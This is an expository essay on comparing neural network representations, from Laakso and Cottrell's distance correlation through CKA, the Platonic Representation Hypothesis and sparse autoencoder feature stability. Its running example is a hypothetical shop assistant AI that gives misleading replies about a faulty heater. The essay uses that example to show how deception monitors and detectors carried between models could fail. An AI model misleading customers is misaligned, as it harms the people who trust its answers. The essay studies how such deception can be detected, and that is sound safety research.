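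Moving, rotating or reflecting all the points in a space together leaves the distances between them unchanged. Stretching the whole space evenly changes the distances but not their correlation with another list of distances. Laakso and Cottrell count both properties as advantages, since these changes don't affect which points are close to which. Researchers had already used tree diagrams to see how networks grouped their inputs. The diagram for NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce written English, placed the hard "c" next to "k" and separated vowels from consonants. But researchers could compare two such trees only by eye, and Laakso and Cottrell wanted a numerical measure of similarity.

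A correlation of 1 doesn't prove that two networks have the same geometry. If the distances in the second network had been 12, 14 and 15, the correlation would also have been 1, because each is ten more than the matching distance in the first network. But those distances form a nearly equilateral triangle, while the first network's triangle is long and thin. Brown and Farivar, in *The topology of representational geometry*, argue that typical comparisons of pairwise distances in neuroscience can't capture the shape of a space, and Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues warn that such comparisons can lead to wrong conclusions about mechanism.

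### The colour networks

Laakso and Cottrell tried the method on networks that learned to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. The original data for each sample were 61 readings of light at different wavelengths. They presented the samples in four ways, which they compared to the sense organs of four species:

| Encoding | What the network received for each sample |
|---|---|
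| Real | 12 readings, as numbers between 0 and 1 |
| Binary | the same readings as 96 ones and zeros |
| Gaussian | the same readings, each spread over five units |
| Sequential | the three digits of the sample's place in the list |

The sequential encoding contains no readings, but a network can still learn from it because the samples were listed by colour. The first 115 were red, the next 120 yellow, and so on.

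They trained five networks on each encoding, all with three units in the middle layer but with different random starting weights. They gave each network all 627 samples, which produced 196,251 distances per network. Correlations between networks with the same encoding were above 0.87, and correlations between networks with real, binary and Gaussian encodings were above 0.8. Correlations between these networks and the sequential ones were somewhat lower.

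The distances between samples in the real encoding had a correlation of nearly 1 with those in the Gaussian encoding, so it isn't surprising that the networks ended up alike. The distances in the binary encoding had a correlation of only about 0.6 with those in each of the other two, which makes its result more impressive.

In a second experiment, Laakso and Cottrell varied the number of middle units from one to ten, using all 61 readings for the real encoding and a variation on the sequential one. Networks with one or two units failed to learn the task. For the rest, the average correlation between networks of different sizes was 0.93 with either encoding. The correlation between the middle layer and the input was only 0.23 for the real encoding and 0.33 for the sequential one, so the networks hadn't simply copied their inputs.

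But the correlation between networks with different encodings was now only about 0.3. Laakso and Cottrell think this is most likely because they trained these networks for less time. Even so, the result is awkward for anyone who uses geometry to decide whether two networks share a concept. If two networks put the same samples into the same five categories, we would usually say that both can recognise red, but these networks have little in common geometrically.

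High scores need some caution too, because training pushes every network to put samples of the same colour close together. Suppose that two networks squeeze each colour into a single point, and that the distances between the five points vary by about 20 per cent around their average. Suppose also that these distances are unrelated in the two networks, so that red is nearest to purple in one and to green in the other. About a fifth of all pairs are of the same colour and have a distance of zero in both networks. The correlation is then approximately

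$$r = \frac{p}{p + s^2} = \frac{0.2}{0.2 + 0.2^2} \approx 0.83$$

where $p$ is the proportion of pairs with the same colour and $s$ is the variation in the distances between colours, as a fraction of their average. So two networks could score above 0.8 by sharing nothing except the five groups their trainers asked for.

Townsend found something like this in networks that recognise faces. Networks with 5 to 25 middle units were highly accurate, and Laakso and Cottrell's method gave average correlations between networks of 0.83 for one set of photographs and 0.74 for another. Townsend then averaged the activations for each person and compared only the distances between these averages. The correlation fell to 0.07 for both sets. The networks grouped each person's photographs together, but they arranged the people almost arbitrarily relative to each other.

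Churchland thought the distances between prototypes had to reflect similarities between the things they represent. Correlations between the averages were much higher in larger networks with 80 middle units, at 0.81 and 0.82. Townsend also found that networks trained on various colour tasks developed consistent arrangements that matched people's judgements about colour. So networks can share more than a set of groups, but a single score for all the points isn't enough to show that they do.

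### Different background information

Churchland welcomed the colour results as a decisive answer to the challenge. In 1998, he held that a point gets its content from its position relative to other points with content, and from its causal relations to things in the environment, rather than from its position along the axes.

Fodor and Lepore replied that Churchland had confused two kinds of space. The dimensions of an activation space are units in a network or neurons in a brain, whereas the dimensions in their challenge were properties that a thinker uses to characterise things. Laakso and Cottrell had explained how creatures with different numbers of neurons could be in similar brain states. Fodor and Lepore thought this had nothing in particular to do with meaning, and compared it to explaining how a valve and a transistor can both be amplifiers.

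Their own question was how people with different beliefs can have similar concepts. Suppose you think Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara, and I have never heard of Guadalajara. Your concept of Nebraska then has a position on a dimension that mine lacks, and we need some way to decide how much this matters. In another of their examples, two people agree about how hard, dark and heavy rocks are, but one of them also thinks rocks are more animate than turtles. Their concepts of rocks match on the three shared dimensions, yet we might well deny that the concepts are similar.

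Shea (2003), in *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*, replies that part of this argument relies on an idea Churchland had given up, that each unit stands for a property. On that idea, adding a unit would add a dimension of meaning. But if meaning depends on how the points are arranged, a network with three units and one with ten can have the same dimensions of meaning. This is a good reply to the claim that networks of different sizes can't share contents, but it doesn't resolve the Guadalajara case.

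Francisco Calvo Garzón raises the same difficulty for networks. As Shea reports the objection, networks that learn from different samples, or from the same samples in a different order, would almost certainly arrange their points differently. The order may not matter much, because Laakso and Cottrell shuffled the samples in their second experiment and networks with the same encoding still had similar arrangements. Different samples are a more serious problem, because all their networks learned from the same ones. The high scores therefore show little about how thinkers could share a concept after learning different things.

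The heating engineer's state for thermostats may be close to the states for sensors and valves, while the customer's is close to those for cold bedrooms and heating bills. If we measured the distances between all these states in each person, the correlation between the two sets of distances could easily be low, even though the two people have no trouble talking about thermostats. We could raise the correlation by leaving out the sensors and valves, but then much of the result would come from our choice of stimuli.

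Churchland's supporters can reply, as Harman and Block do, that similar concepts are good enough. Fodor and Lepore object that the idea of similar contents makes no sense unless contents can also be identical. Shea agrees but points out that Laakso and Cottrell's measure allows for identity, as the limiting case where the correlation is perfect. It doesn't matter that two networks would hardly ever reach that limit. That seems right, though we would still have to decide how far below 1 a score can fall before we stop calling two concepts the same.

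### Similarity without truth or error

Fodor and Lepore also doubt that similarity of content could replace sameness of content, even if we could measure similarity. The sentence "Nixon is dead" is true if Nixon is dead. If we knew only that "is dead" meant something similar to being dead, it might mean being in a coma on one's deathbed, and then the sentence could be true while Nixon was alive.

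Similarity also causes trouble in explaining behaviour. Someone who wants a diamond has a reason to go to a shop they believe sells diamonds, but may have no reason to go if they believe it sells something very similar. Two landscapes can be nearly identical except that one has a tiger in it, and minds exist partly to notice such differences. A deception monitor also has to detect small differences, because the assistant's remark that a heater passed its factory tests may be almost word for word the same when it is honest and when it is misleading.

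Jacobson argues in *Anxiety about the internal* that comparing the similarities between stimuli with the similarities between neural responses does not establish the conditions under which a response would be true or false. One commenter replied that similarity can at least provide conditions of accuracy. For example, a toddler's blocky toy aeroplane is a less accurate model of a particular type of plane than a hobbyist's model is, though neither is simply true or false.

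The reply works only if we already know which plane the toy is a model of. If the toy was meant to be a helicopter, it is inaccurate in different ways. Similarly, a network's arrangement can be more or less accurate as an arrangement of colours, but something other than the distances has to make it about colours. Churchland's second condition, about causal relations to the environment, could do this, but his theory would then have to separate the right causes from the wrong ones.

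### Clusters as vehicles

Shea accepts much of this but argues that geometry only identifies the vehicles, and that other facts give them their content. On this account, the vehicles are clusters of nearby points, rather than single units or the exact positions of points. *Content and its vehicles in connectionist systems* (Shea, 2007) develops the account further.

The argument for clusters starts with the fact that each layer passes its activations to the next through fixed weights, so activations that are close together have similar effects on the next layer. Clusters also help explain why a network can often classify samples that weren't in its training data. Individual activations can't easily explain this, since the new ones differ from all the old ones. But researchers often find that the new samples fall into clusters that formed during training, so the network treats them like samples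 from training.

Shea determines what a cluster represents from the training samples that produce activations in it and that the network classifies correctly. The cluster represents the task-relevant property that these samples share and that distinguishes them from the samples in other clusters. For example, one of NETtalk's clusters represented vowels, although its training targets were only individual sounds. If a consonant fell into that cluster, the network would be misrepresenting it as a vowel. Shea's account therefore allows for error, whereas an account based only on distances does not.

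It also means that two networks can share contents without a high similarity score. Townsend's small face networks could share a representation of each person even though they arranged the people differently. The engineer and the customer could share a concept of thermostats if each had a cluster for them, wherever the cluster was. Shea does take a very high score on Laakso and Cottrell's test as sufficient for two networks' clusters to have the same contents, if the networks learned the same task from the same samples.

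One weakness of this account is that the content of the clusters depends on the content of the outputs, which in these networks comes from the people who trained them. That is straightforward when there are five output units for five colours, but a language model produces words, and nobody assigned one of its outputs to deception. Another weakness is that clusters can have vague boundaries and contain smaller clusters. If lies formed a small cluster inside a larger cluster of false statements, two teams could disagree about whether a new reply belonged with the lies because they had grouped the points at different scales.

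### A rectangle with two honest corners

Even if two networks have exactly the same geometry, we may not be able to tell from it which parts correspond. Suppose a network represents replies from the shop's assistant by whether they are true and whether they are deceptive, and these two properties vary independently. Four typical replies form the corners of a rectangle: an honest truth, a misleading truth such as the remark about the factory tests, an honest mistake and a lie.

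Let the honest corners be 3 units from the deceptive ones, and the true corners 4 units from the false ones. The diagonals are then 5 units long. If we reflect the rectangle so that honest and deceptive change places, all six distances stay the same:

| Pair of corners | Distance | The same pair after the swap | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| honest truth and misleading truth | 3 | misleading truth and honest truth | 3 |
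| honest mistake and lie | 3 | lie and honest mistake | 3 |
| honest truth and honest mistake | 4 | misleading truth and lie | 4 |
| misleading truth and lie | 4 | honest truth and honest mistake | 4 |
| honest truth and lie | 5 | misleading truth and honest mistake | 5 |
| misleading truth and honest mistake | 5 | honest truth and lie | 5 |

Churchland thought that we could usually match two networks by shape alone. We would connect the prototypes in each network with lines and look for the way to fit one shape onto the other. Townsend gives his formula for scoring the fit:

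$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \text{average of } \frac{|AB - A'B'|}{AB + A'B'}$$

Here $AB$ is the length of a line in one network and $A'B'$ is the length of the matching line in the other. If two networks both have our rectangle, four matches get a perfect score of 1, although Churchland expected that there would generally be only one good match. One of the four is correct, one swaps honest and deceptive, one swaps true and false, and one swaps both. If researchers used shape alone to transfer a deception detector from one network to the other, two of the four matches would give them a detector that flagged honest replies.

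If the shape were less regular, with lies further out than the other replies in both networks, only one match would be perfect. Researchers who already knew which corner represents lies in the first network could then find the corresponding corner in the second.

Laakso and Cottrell avoid the matching problem by labelling each point with the stimulus that produced it. If both networks receive the same four replies, we can pair their points for the misleading truth, which rules out the reflected match. But the label records what caused the activation, which isn't part of the geometry. We also call the reply "misleading" because of what we know about the heater and the assistant's aims.

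The labels also don't ensure that the second network has classified the replies correctly. Suppose its trainers mixed up their instructions, so that it treats honest replies as deceptive and deceptive ones as honest. The four replies could still form the same rectangle in its middle layer, with the same six distances, so its similarity to a correctly trained network would be 1. Researchers would have to look at what the later layers do with each corner to discover the mistake.

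## Comparing whole activation spaces in today's models

Laakso and Cottrell compared networks that had all learned to sort the same colour samples and had at most ten units in the middle layer. A layer of a current language model has thousands of units, and researchers now compare models that learned from quite different data, such as text and photographs. They also have many more comparison methods to choose from. *Mind over metrics*, an essay for neuroscientists in The Transmitter, cites a review that found well over 30 in use. The recent argument about whether large models represent the world alike depends mostly on three methods.

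### Three scores

For each score, both networks receive the same $n$ inputs, or $n$ matched pairs such as photographs and their captions.

The first score is distance correlation, which neuroscientists call representational similarity analysis. It is Laakso and Cottrell's correlation between two lists of distances, but researchers now often replace the distances with their ranks, from shortest to longest. With ranks, any stretching that keeps the distances in the same order also leaves the score unchanged.

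Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, uses dot products instead of distances (the "alignment" in its name just means similarity). Researchers first subtract the average activation from every point, so that each space is centred on zero. If $K_{ij}$ is then the dot product of points $i$ and $j$ in the first network, and $L_{ij}$ the dot product in the second,

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij} L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}^2}\ \sqrt{\sum_{i,j} L_{ij}^2}}$$

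Rotating the activations or rescaling them all equally doesn't change the CKA score. Large dot products count most, so the score depends heavily on the few directions along which the activations vary most. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) compared image and text models and found that three directions carried 80 per cent of the weight. According to The Transmitter, CKA and distance correlation become equivalent once we add a centring step to distance correlation.

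The third score, mutual nearest neighbours, only asks which inputs are close to which. If $N_x(i)$ is the set of the $k$ inputs closest to input $i$ in the first network, and $N_y(i)$ the same for the second,

$$\text{neighbour agreement} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_x(i) \cap N_y(i)|}{k}$$

This ignores the distances themselves, the order of the $k$ neighbours, and how everything further away is arranged.

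These differences can reverse a verdict. Suppose three networks each place six messages from the shop's assistant along a single line:

| Message | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| honest, about a heater | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| misleading, about a heater | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| honest, about a loan | 10 | 1 | 100 |
| misleading, about a loan | 11 | 11 | 101 |
| greeting in Spanish | 100 | 100 | 10 |
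| another greeting in Spanish | 101 | 101 | 11 |

Network A puts messages on the same subject next to each other. Network B puts the two honest messages together and the two misleading ones together. Network C has the same pairs as A, but the greetings and the loans have changed places. With one neighbour per message, the scores are:

| Comparison | Distance correlation | CKA | Neighbour agreement |
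|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| A and C | 0.04 | 0.11 | 1.00 |

A and B are nearly the same by CKA, although one groups the replies by subject and the other by honesty. This is because the greetings are so far from everything else that they account for almost the whole score. A and C are identical by neighbour agreement. These scores are all correct, but choosing one means deciding which differences between networks count.

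### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when their training data and objectives differ. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. In this analogy, photographs and sentences are the shadows, and better models recover more of the reality that produces them.

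They first compared 78 vision models. The models that could do the most tasks in a standard benchmark resembled each other closely, while the weaker ones varied. They then gave photographs from Wikipedia to vision models and the captions to language models. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision models. They also found that the arrangement of colours derived from language models was roughly the same as the one derived from which colours occur together in images, and that both resembled the arrangement in human perception.

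They back this up with an argument about an idealised world:

1. The world consists of separate events, and each event has exactly one photograph and exactly one description.
2. Some learning methods make the dot product of two activations reflect how much more often two observations $a$ and $b$ occur close together than they would by chance:

$$x_a \cdot x_b \approx \log \frac{P(a, b)}{P(a)\,P(b)} + \text{constant}$$

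3. Since photographs and descriptions match one to one, two photographs occur together exactly as often as their descriptions do.
4. So a network that learns from photographs and one that learns from descriptions end up with the same dot products, apart from the constant.

The first step doesn't hold in the real world, as Huh and colleagues acknowledge. A belief in freedom of speech is hard to convey in an image, and a description of a total eclipse leaves out a good deal. They therefore expect two models to converge only as far as their data carry the same information. Even complete convergence wouldn't resolve Landau and Keren's objection that correlation can't determine what activations represent.

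The agreement was also low, with the best match between a language model and a vision model scoring 0.16 out of 1. With ten neighbours per input, this means the two models shared fewer than two on average, compared with about a tenth of one by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" first used CKA, which showed only a very weak trend, even between models of the same kind. It justifies switching to neighbours by arguing that the exact similarity of unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter. That is reasonable, but it changes the hypothesis, because models could agree completely about neighbours and still arrange everything else differently, as networks A and C do.

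### What shuffling removes

Wider and deeper models can get higher similarity scores without being any more alike. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two causes.

Wide layers can have a high CKA even when they are unrelated. In a finite sample, units that vary at random and independently still have small accidental correlations. CKA adds up the squares of these correlations, so they can't cancel out, and wider layers have more of them. If two unrelated layers each have $d$ independent units, their CKA on $n$ inputs is roughly $d/(d+n)$. With 1,024 inputs, that is 0.5 for layers of 1,024 units and 0.8 for layers of 4,096. Units in real networks depend on each other, which makes the effect smaller, but it still grows with width.

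Neighbour agreement has a much lower chance level, which doesn't depend on width. If two spaces are unrelated, each of an input's $k$ neighbours in the first space is equally likely to be any of the other $n-1$ inputs in the second. The probability that it is one of the $k$ neighbours there is

$$\frac{k}{n-1}$$

For 10 neighbours among 1,001 inputs, this is 10/1,000, or 0.01.

The other cause is the number of layers. Researchers rarely know which layers of two models correspond, so they compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two models with 32 layers each give 1,024 comparisons. The highest of many scores tends to be high even if every score is due to chance, just as the highest of ten dice rolls averages 5.8 while a single roll averages 3.5.

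A shuffling test corrects for both:

1. Compare all the layers and record the highest score, $s$.
2. Shuffle the captions, so that each photograph has a random caption. Use the same shuffle for every layer.
3. Compare all the layers again and record the highest score.
4. Repeat the shuffling a few hundred times, and find the threshold $t$ that only about 5 per cent of the scores exceed.
5. Report the corrected score:

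$$s_{\text{corrected}} = \max\left(\frac{s - t}{1 - t},\ 0\right)$$

Suppose two models have a CKA of 0.6, but shuffling the captions often produces a CKA of 0.5. The corrected score is (0.6 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.2. A perfect score stays at 1, and any score that shuffling could easily produce becomes 0.

Gröger and colleagues applied the test to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, using 1,024 photographs and captions. The correction lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, and CKA scores no longer rose systematically with model size. The correlation for neighbour agreement stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that uses only short distances showed no similarity after the correction, so the models shared neighbours but not the distances between them.

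According to the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, networks are converging on shared neighbourhoods. This is a weaker claim than the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, since two spaces with the same overall geometry must also have the same neighbours.

### Which inputs are related, and how far apart they are

You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, object that this comparison changes two things at once. Neighbour agreement is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on something like distances. The contrast between them could be due to either difference. You and colleagues therefore test all four combinations:

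| | Which inputs are related | How far apart they are |
|---|---|---|
| Local | shared neighbours | shared neighbours at matching distances |
| Global | shared links in a spanning tree | shared links of matching length |

A spanning tree connects all the inputs to each other, directly or through others, without any loops. The shortest such tree is like the cheapest cable network for a group of villages. We can build it by adding the shortest link first, then the next shortest, and so on, skipping any link between inputs that already have a connection. For $n$ inputs, this always takes $n-1$ links. If $T_x$ and $T_y$ are the sets of links for two networks,

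$$\text{tree agreement} = \frac{|T_x \cap T_y|}{n-1}$$

The score counts only which inputs each link joins and ignores its length. To bring distances back in, You and colleagues give each shared link or neighbour a weight between 0 and 1:

$$w_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\big|\log D_x(i,j) - \log D_y(i,j)\big|}{\tau}\right)$$

Here $D_x(i,j)$ and $D_y(i,j)$ are the distances between inputs $i$ and $j$ in the two networks, after rescaling to make the spaces comparable. A smaller $\tau$ makes the test stricter. If one distance is 10 per cent longer than the other, the weight is 0.91 when $\tau$ is 1, 0.39 when $\tau$ is 0.1, and less than 0.0001 when $\tau$ is 0.01.

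The models and data were of the same kind as in the earlier test, again with 204 pairs of models and with the correction for chance. Without the weights, both neighbour agreement and tree agreement were above chance for every pair, and both generally rose with the size of the models. Adding the weights lowered both by similar amounts:

| Strictness | Local score that remained | Global score that remained |
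|---|---|---|
| $\tau = 1$ | 86% | 83% |
| $\tau = 0.1$ | 39% | 35% |
| $\tau = 0.01$ | 6% | 5% |

Some fall in scores is inevitable because the weights can only reduce them. It is more telling that the rise with model size also flattened as the test became stricter. Local and global scores diverged only under very strict tests. At $\tau = 0.0001$, local agreement was still above chance for 90 per cent of the pairs, and global agreement for 40 per cent. Models of video and text showed much the same pattern.

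So the important difference may be between relations and distances, rather than between local and global. But the spanning tree isn't purely global. It always includes the link between each input and its nearest neighbour, and these make up at least half of its links. Networks A and C have the same nearest neighbours but none of the same longer links, and their tree agreement is still 0.6. The tree's nearest-neighbour links may partly explain why tree agreement and neighbour agreement had a correlation of 0.97 across the 204 pairs.

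The distances may also match better than the strict tests suggest. Keeping 86 per cent of the score at $\tau = 1$ is about what we would expect if the two distances for each shared pair differed by a sixth. Whether a sixth is a small difference depends on how much distances vary in these spaces. If nearly all distances are similar, unrelated pairs could match equally well.

### Ten neighbours among millions

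A set of 1,024 photographs may include only a few vehicles besides a particular red sports car, so any two models that can recognise vehicles will place it near the same neighbours. In a set of millions, a vision model can match the picture with cars in the same pose, while a language model can match its caption with others about the same make of car, so the neighbours differ even though both groupings are sensible.

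Koepke and colleagues tested this by enlarging the set. With ten neighbours, agreement between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 among 1,024 samples to 0.008 among 15 million. Two models of the same kind, such as two sizes of one language model, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger sets. Agreement between vision and language held steady when the number of neighbours was kept at 1 per cent of the set. The original test also used about 1 per cent, ten neighbours out of 1,024, so it measured agreement about broad categories, as did later tests on sets of that size.

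In tests with captions of up to 500 words, longer captions made vision and language models more similar, but the gains mostly stopped by 250 words. The similarity reached 83 to 92 per cent of that between two vision models when measured by CKA, but only 51 to 58 per cent when measured by distance correlation. The rise in similarity with language models' ability has also levelled off. Recent language models do better on tests of reasoning and knowledge than those of 2024, but their neighbours agree with a vision model's less than the earlier trend predicted.

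Results for models of the same kind matter more for moving a deception detector from one language model to another, and they are much better. Six language models from different families ordered the captions within a category in nearly the same way, with distance correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. However, the captions described photographs, so we can infer little from them about how a model treats misleading truths.

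### Shared attributes

Why would models agree about neighbours but not about distances? Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, trace the agreement to attributes that things in the world share. In their model, an activation is a sum of directions, one for each attribute of the input:

$$x = \sum_{a} m_a d_a + \text{noise}$$

An input's attributes don't depend on the network, but each network has its own direction $d_a$ and strength $m_a$ for each attribute. If the directions are nearly perpendicular and the noise is small, the dot product of two activations depends mainly on the attributes the inputs share.

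A reply that misleads a customer about a faulty heater might have the attributes *heater*, *fault*, *sales talk* and *misleading*. Another such reply shares all four, so every network of this type puts the two close together. But one network may give *heater* a large strength and *misleading* a small one, while another does the opposite, so the distances from these replies to others will differ between the two networks.

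To test the idea, Bangachev and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on 30 sets of activations from models of text, images or both. Neighbours usually matched more when computed from the autoencoders' features than from the original activations, especially between text and images. This fits the theory but doesn't establish it, because shared parts needn't be parts of meaning, as Grindrod's cut-up words illustrated.

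They also view width differently. Directions can be closer to perpendicular in a wider layer, so they think wide models may really be more alike, and not just appear so by chance.

Their most useful result for safety work is that common English words had more similar neighbours across language models and other text models than less common words did. The pattern fitted noise proportional to one over the square root of a word's frequency, so a word 100 times rarer would have ten times the noise. It persisted when they used only single-token words and when they looked at one part of speech at a time. The models had at most 4 billion parameters, and the largest current models may have learned many more words well.

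### Networks that read a single pixel

Two networks can also get a high similarity score when they rely on entirely different properties. Dujmović and colleagues trained an image classifier on ordinary photographs in ten categories, such as dogs and ships. They then added one coloured pixel to each photograph, always in the same place for a given category, and trained another network on the altered photographs. The second network learned to rely on the pixel, so its accuracy was almost perfect when the pixel was present and close to chance when it was absent.

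The researchers had positioned the pixels to match the first network's arrangement of classes. If that network put dogs near cats and far from ships, the dog pixel was near the cat pixel and far from the ship pixel. On photographs with these pixels, the distance correlation between the two networks was almost as high as between two ordinary networks. It was much lower when the positions didn't follow the first network's arrangement, or when the test photographs didn't have these pixels.

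They did the same with recordings from macaque brains, using a small patch instead of a pixel. The network that relied on the patch matched the brain activity as well as an ordinary network did. Because the researchers arranged the coincidence themselves in these experiments, it might seem irrelevant to normal data. So in their last experiment, on human brain activity, they placed the pixels without using the brain data. They only put the pixels for living things closer to each other than to the pixels for objects, and the pixels for faces closer to each other than to the pixels for bodies. That was enough to match the score of an ordinary network.

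Many real properties follow such a hierarchy. Dogs resemble cats more than ships in shape, colour and texture, so a network that relies on shape and one that relies on texture could get a high similarity score. Dujmović and colleagues don't show that this explains any published result. They recommend varying the test inputs, running experiments that separate the candidate properties, and saying that two systems have similar geometries rather than that they are similar.

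Someone who thinks a representation is only its place in a geometry could reply that the two networks do represent the photographs alike. But on that view, they stop doing so as soon as we remove the pixels, which is odd. In the shop, the misleading replies might also be the most enthusiastically worded. A model that tracks deception and a model that tracks enthusiasm would then match on most replies, but differ when the assistant misled someone in a flat tone.

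### One rare concept in a large space

Agreement between two models about which inputs are neighbours is evidence that they group inputs in similar ways, which makes it more likely that a category in one has a counterpart in the other. This agreement doesn't identify the property that the inputs in a group share, and a score for the whole space provides almost no evidence about a rare concept.

Suppose we compare two models on 1,000 of the assistant's replies, ten of which are deceptive. Each of the 990 honest replies has the same neighbours in both models, while each deceptive reply has entirely different ones. Neighbour agreement is still 0.99. Distance correlation isn't much better at detecting the difference, because only 45 of the 499,500 pairs, fewer than one in 10,000, consist of two deceptive replies. CKA can be worse still, because it depends heavily on the directions of greatest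 variation, and honesty may not be one of them. The difference between networks A and B lowered CKA by only about 0.01, though it would be crucial to someone building a deception detector.

The average may also overstate how similarly models represent uncommon kinds of deception. If the result about rare words extends to other rare things, models will represent these kinds of deception less similarly than most of what they process.

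Researchers can improve on the average by looking only at the neighbours of the ten deceptive replies. They would need to use at most nine neighbours for each, since only nine other replies are deceptive. They should also include honest replies on the same subjects and in the same tone. Otherwise, two models could agree perfectly just because both put the replies about heaters together.

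## Matching single features within and between models

Instead of comparing whole spaces, researchers can look for one feature for deception in each model and compare the two. This assumes that models have such features. According to the linear representation hypothesis, they do, because each activation is a sum of directions that stand for properties of the input. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, write the hypothesis as

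$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i(x)\, a_i = A z(x)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the activation for input $x$, $a_i$ is the direction for property $i$, and $z_i(x)$ is the strength of that property in the input. There may be many more properties than dimensions, in which case the equation alone has many solutions for $z$. The hypothesis therefore adds that only a few properties, at most $K$, are present in any one input, and that their strengths can be recovered from the activation. A sparse autoencoder is trained to estimate the directions and strengths. Researchers call its full set of directions a dictionary.

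### Comparing two directions

The usual measure of how close two directions are is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert\, \lVert b \rVert}$$

The cosine between two directions is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. This comparison works within one layer of one model, where the tenth coordinate of both directions refers to the same unit. It doesn't work between two models, even if their layers are the same size. Suppose we copied the shop's assistant, shuffled the units in each layer of the copy, and rewired the connections to match. The copy would give the same replies, and its deception direction would have the same effect, but the cosine between the original's deception direction and the copy's would probably be close to zero.

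Features are easier to match when two autoencoders are trained on the same layer of the same model. If the features are really in the model, both autoencoders should find them.

### Two descriptions of one point

Suppose a layer has just two dimensions. The horizontal axis represents being about a heater, and the vertical axis represents being misleading. A misleading reply about a heater is at the point (1, 1), which we can describe in two ways:

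$$(1, 1) = 1 \cdot (1, 0) + 1 \cdot (0, 1) = 1.41 \cdot (0.71,\ 0.71)$$

In the first description, the reply has one unit of *heater* and one unit of *misleading*. In the second, it has 1.41 units of a single diagonal feature, *misleading about a heater*. Both are exact, so the quality of the reconstruction can't decide between them. The size of the dictionary and the penalty on activity decide instead. If a third of the replies are at (1, 0), a third at (0, 1) and a third at (1, 1), the averages are:

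| Dictionary | Active features per reply | Total activity per reply |
|---|---|---|
| the two axes | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| the two axes and the diagonal | 1.00 | 1.14 |

An autoencoder that can learn three directions can lower its penalty by learning the diagonal as the third. If it could learn only two, it couldn't replace the *misleading* axis with the diagonal, because reconstructing the point (0, 1) would then require a negative activity for *heater*, and activities can't be negative.

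The choice matters to anyone building a monitor. Once the autoencoder has the diagonal, its *misleading* feature is silent on misleading replies about heaters.

The same pressure explains why large autoencoders have features for things as specific as blue squares. Researchers call it feature splitting when several narrower features replace a broad one such as *blue*. But *blue square* also merges *blue* and *square*, so the same change can count as splitting or merging.

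### Different starts and different sizes

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested how much an autoencoder's random initial weights affect the features it learns. They trained two autoencoders with 32,768 features each on the same layer of Pythia 160M, using the same text in the same order. They paired the features one to one to maximize average similarity. Each feature has one direction for detecting it and another for rebuilding the activation. They counted a feature as shared only if both directions had the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7.

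By this test, the two autoencoders shared 42 per cent of their features. Autoencoders with about 131,000 features, trained on the larger model Llama 3 8B, shared 30 per cent. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders on the Pythia layer, about 35 per cent of the features in any one had no match in the other eight.

Many of the unmatched features were easy to interpret. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its assigned partner in the other run was active on fragments of longer words. So a feature that is easy to interpret in one run may not appear in another.

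A cosine of 0.7 is also a fairly lenient threshold, since it corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. The diagonal in our example makes that angle with each axis, so *misleading about a heater* could count as a match for *misleading* or for *heater*. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two directions are hardly ever this close by chance, but they can be this close without representing quite the same thing.

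Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features on one layer of GPT-2. They added features from larger dictionaries to smaller ones and checked whether the reconstruction improved. An improvement meant that the feature supplied information the smaller dictionary lacked, while a worse reconstruction meant that it duplicated information already there. In the 1,536-feature dictionary, 657 features had no close counterpart in the 768-feature dictionary, including one for the phrase "make sure".

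Leask and colleagues also trained a small autoencoder on the directions of a large one, to see whether the large one's features had parts. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The small autoencoder explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the large one's directions, so such breakdowns leave a lot out. They conclude that no single size of autoencoder gives a complete list of indivisible features, and recommend choosing a size to suit the task.

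### What changes between runs

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders from different starts on one layer of GPT-2 and recorded how often each feature had a match in the other runs. On average, a feature had a match in about 75 per cent of them. Roughly half of the features reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the runs, and a tenth in 5 per cent or fewer. These figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, because the dictionaries were smaller and the test ignored the directions used for detection.

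Removing the stable features harmed GPT-2's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features tended to respond to spelling and punctuation, and they activated less often. This is a concern if deception is rare in the training text, because a feature for deception may then be unstable too.

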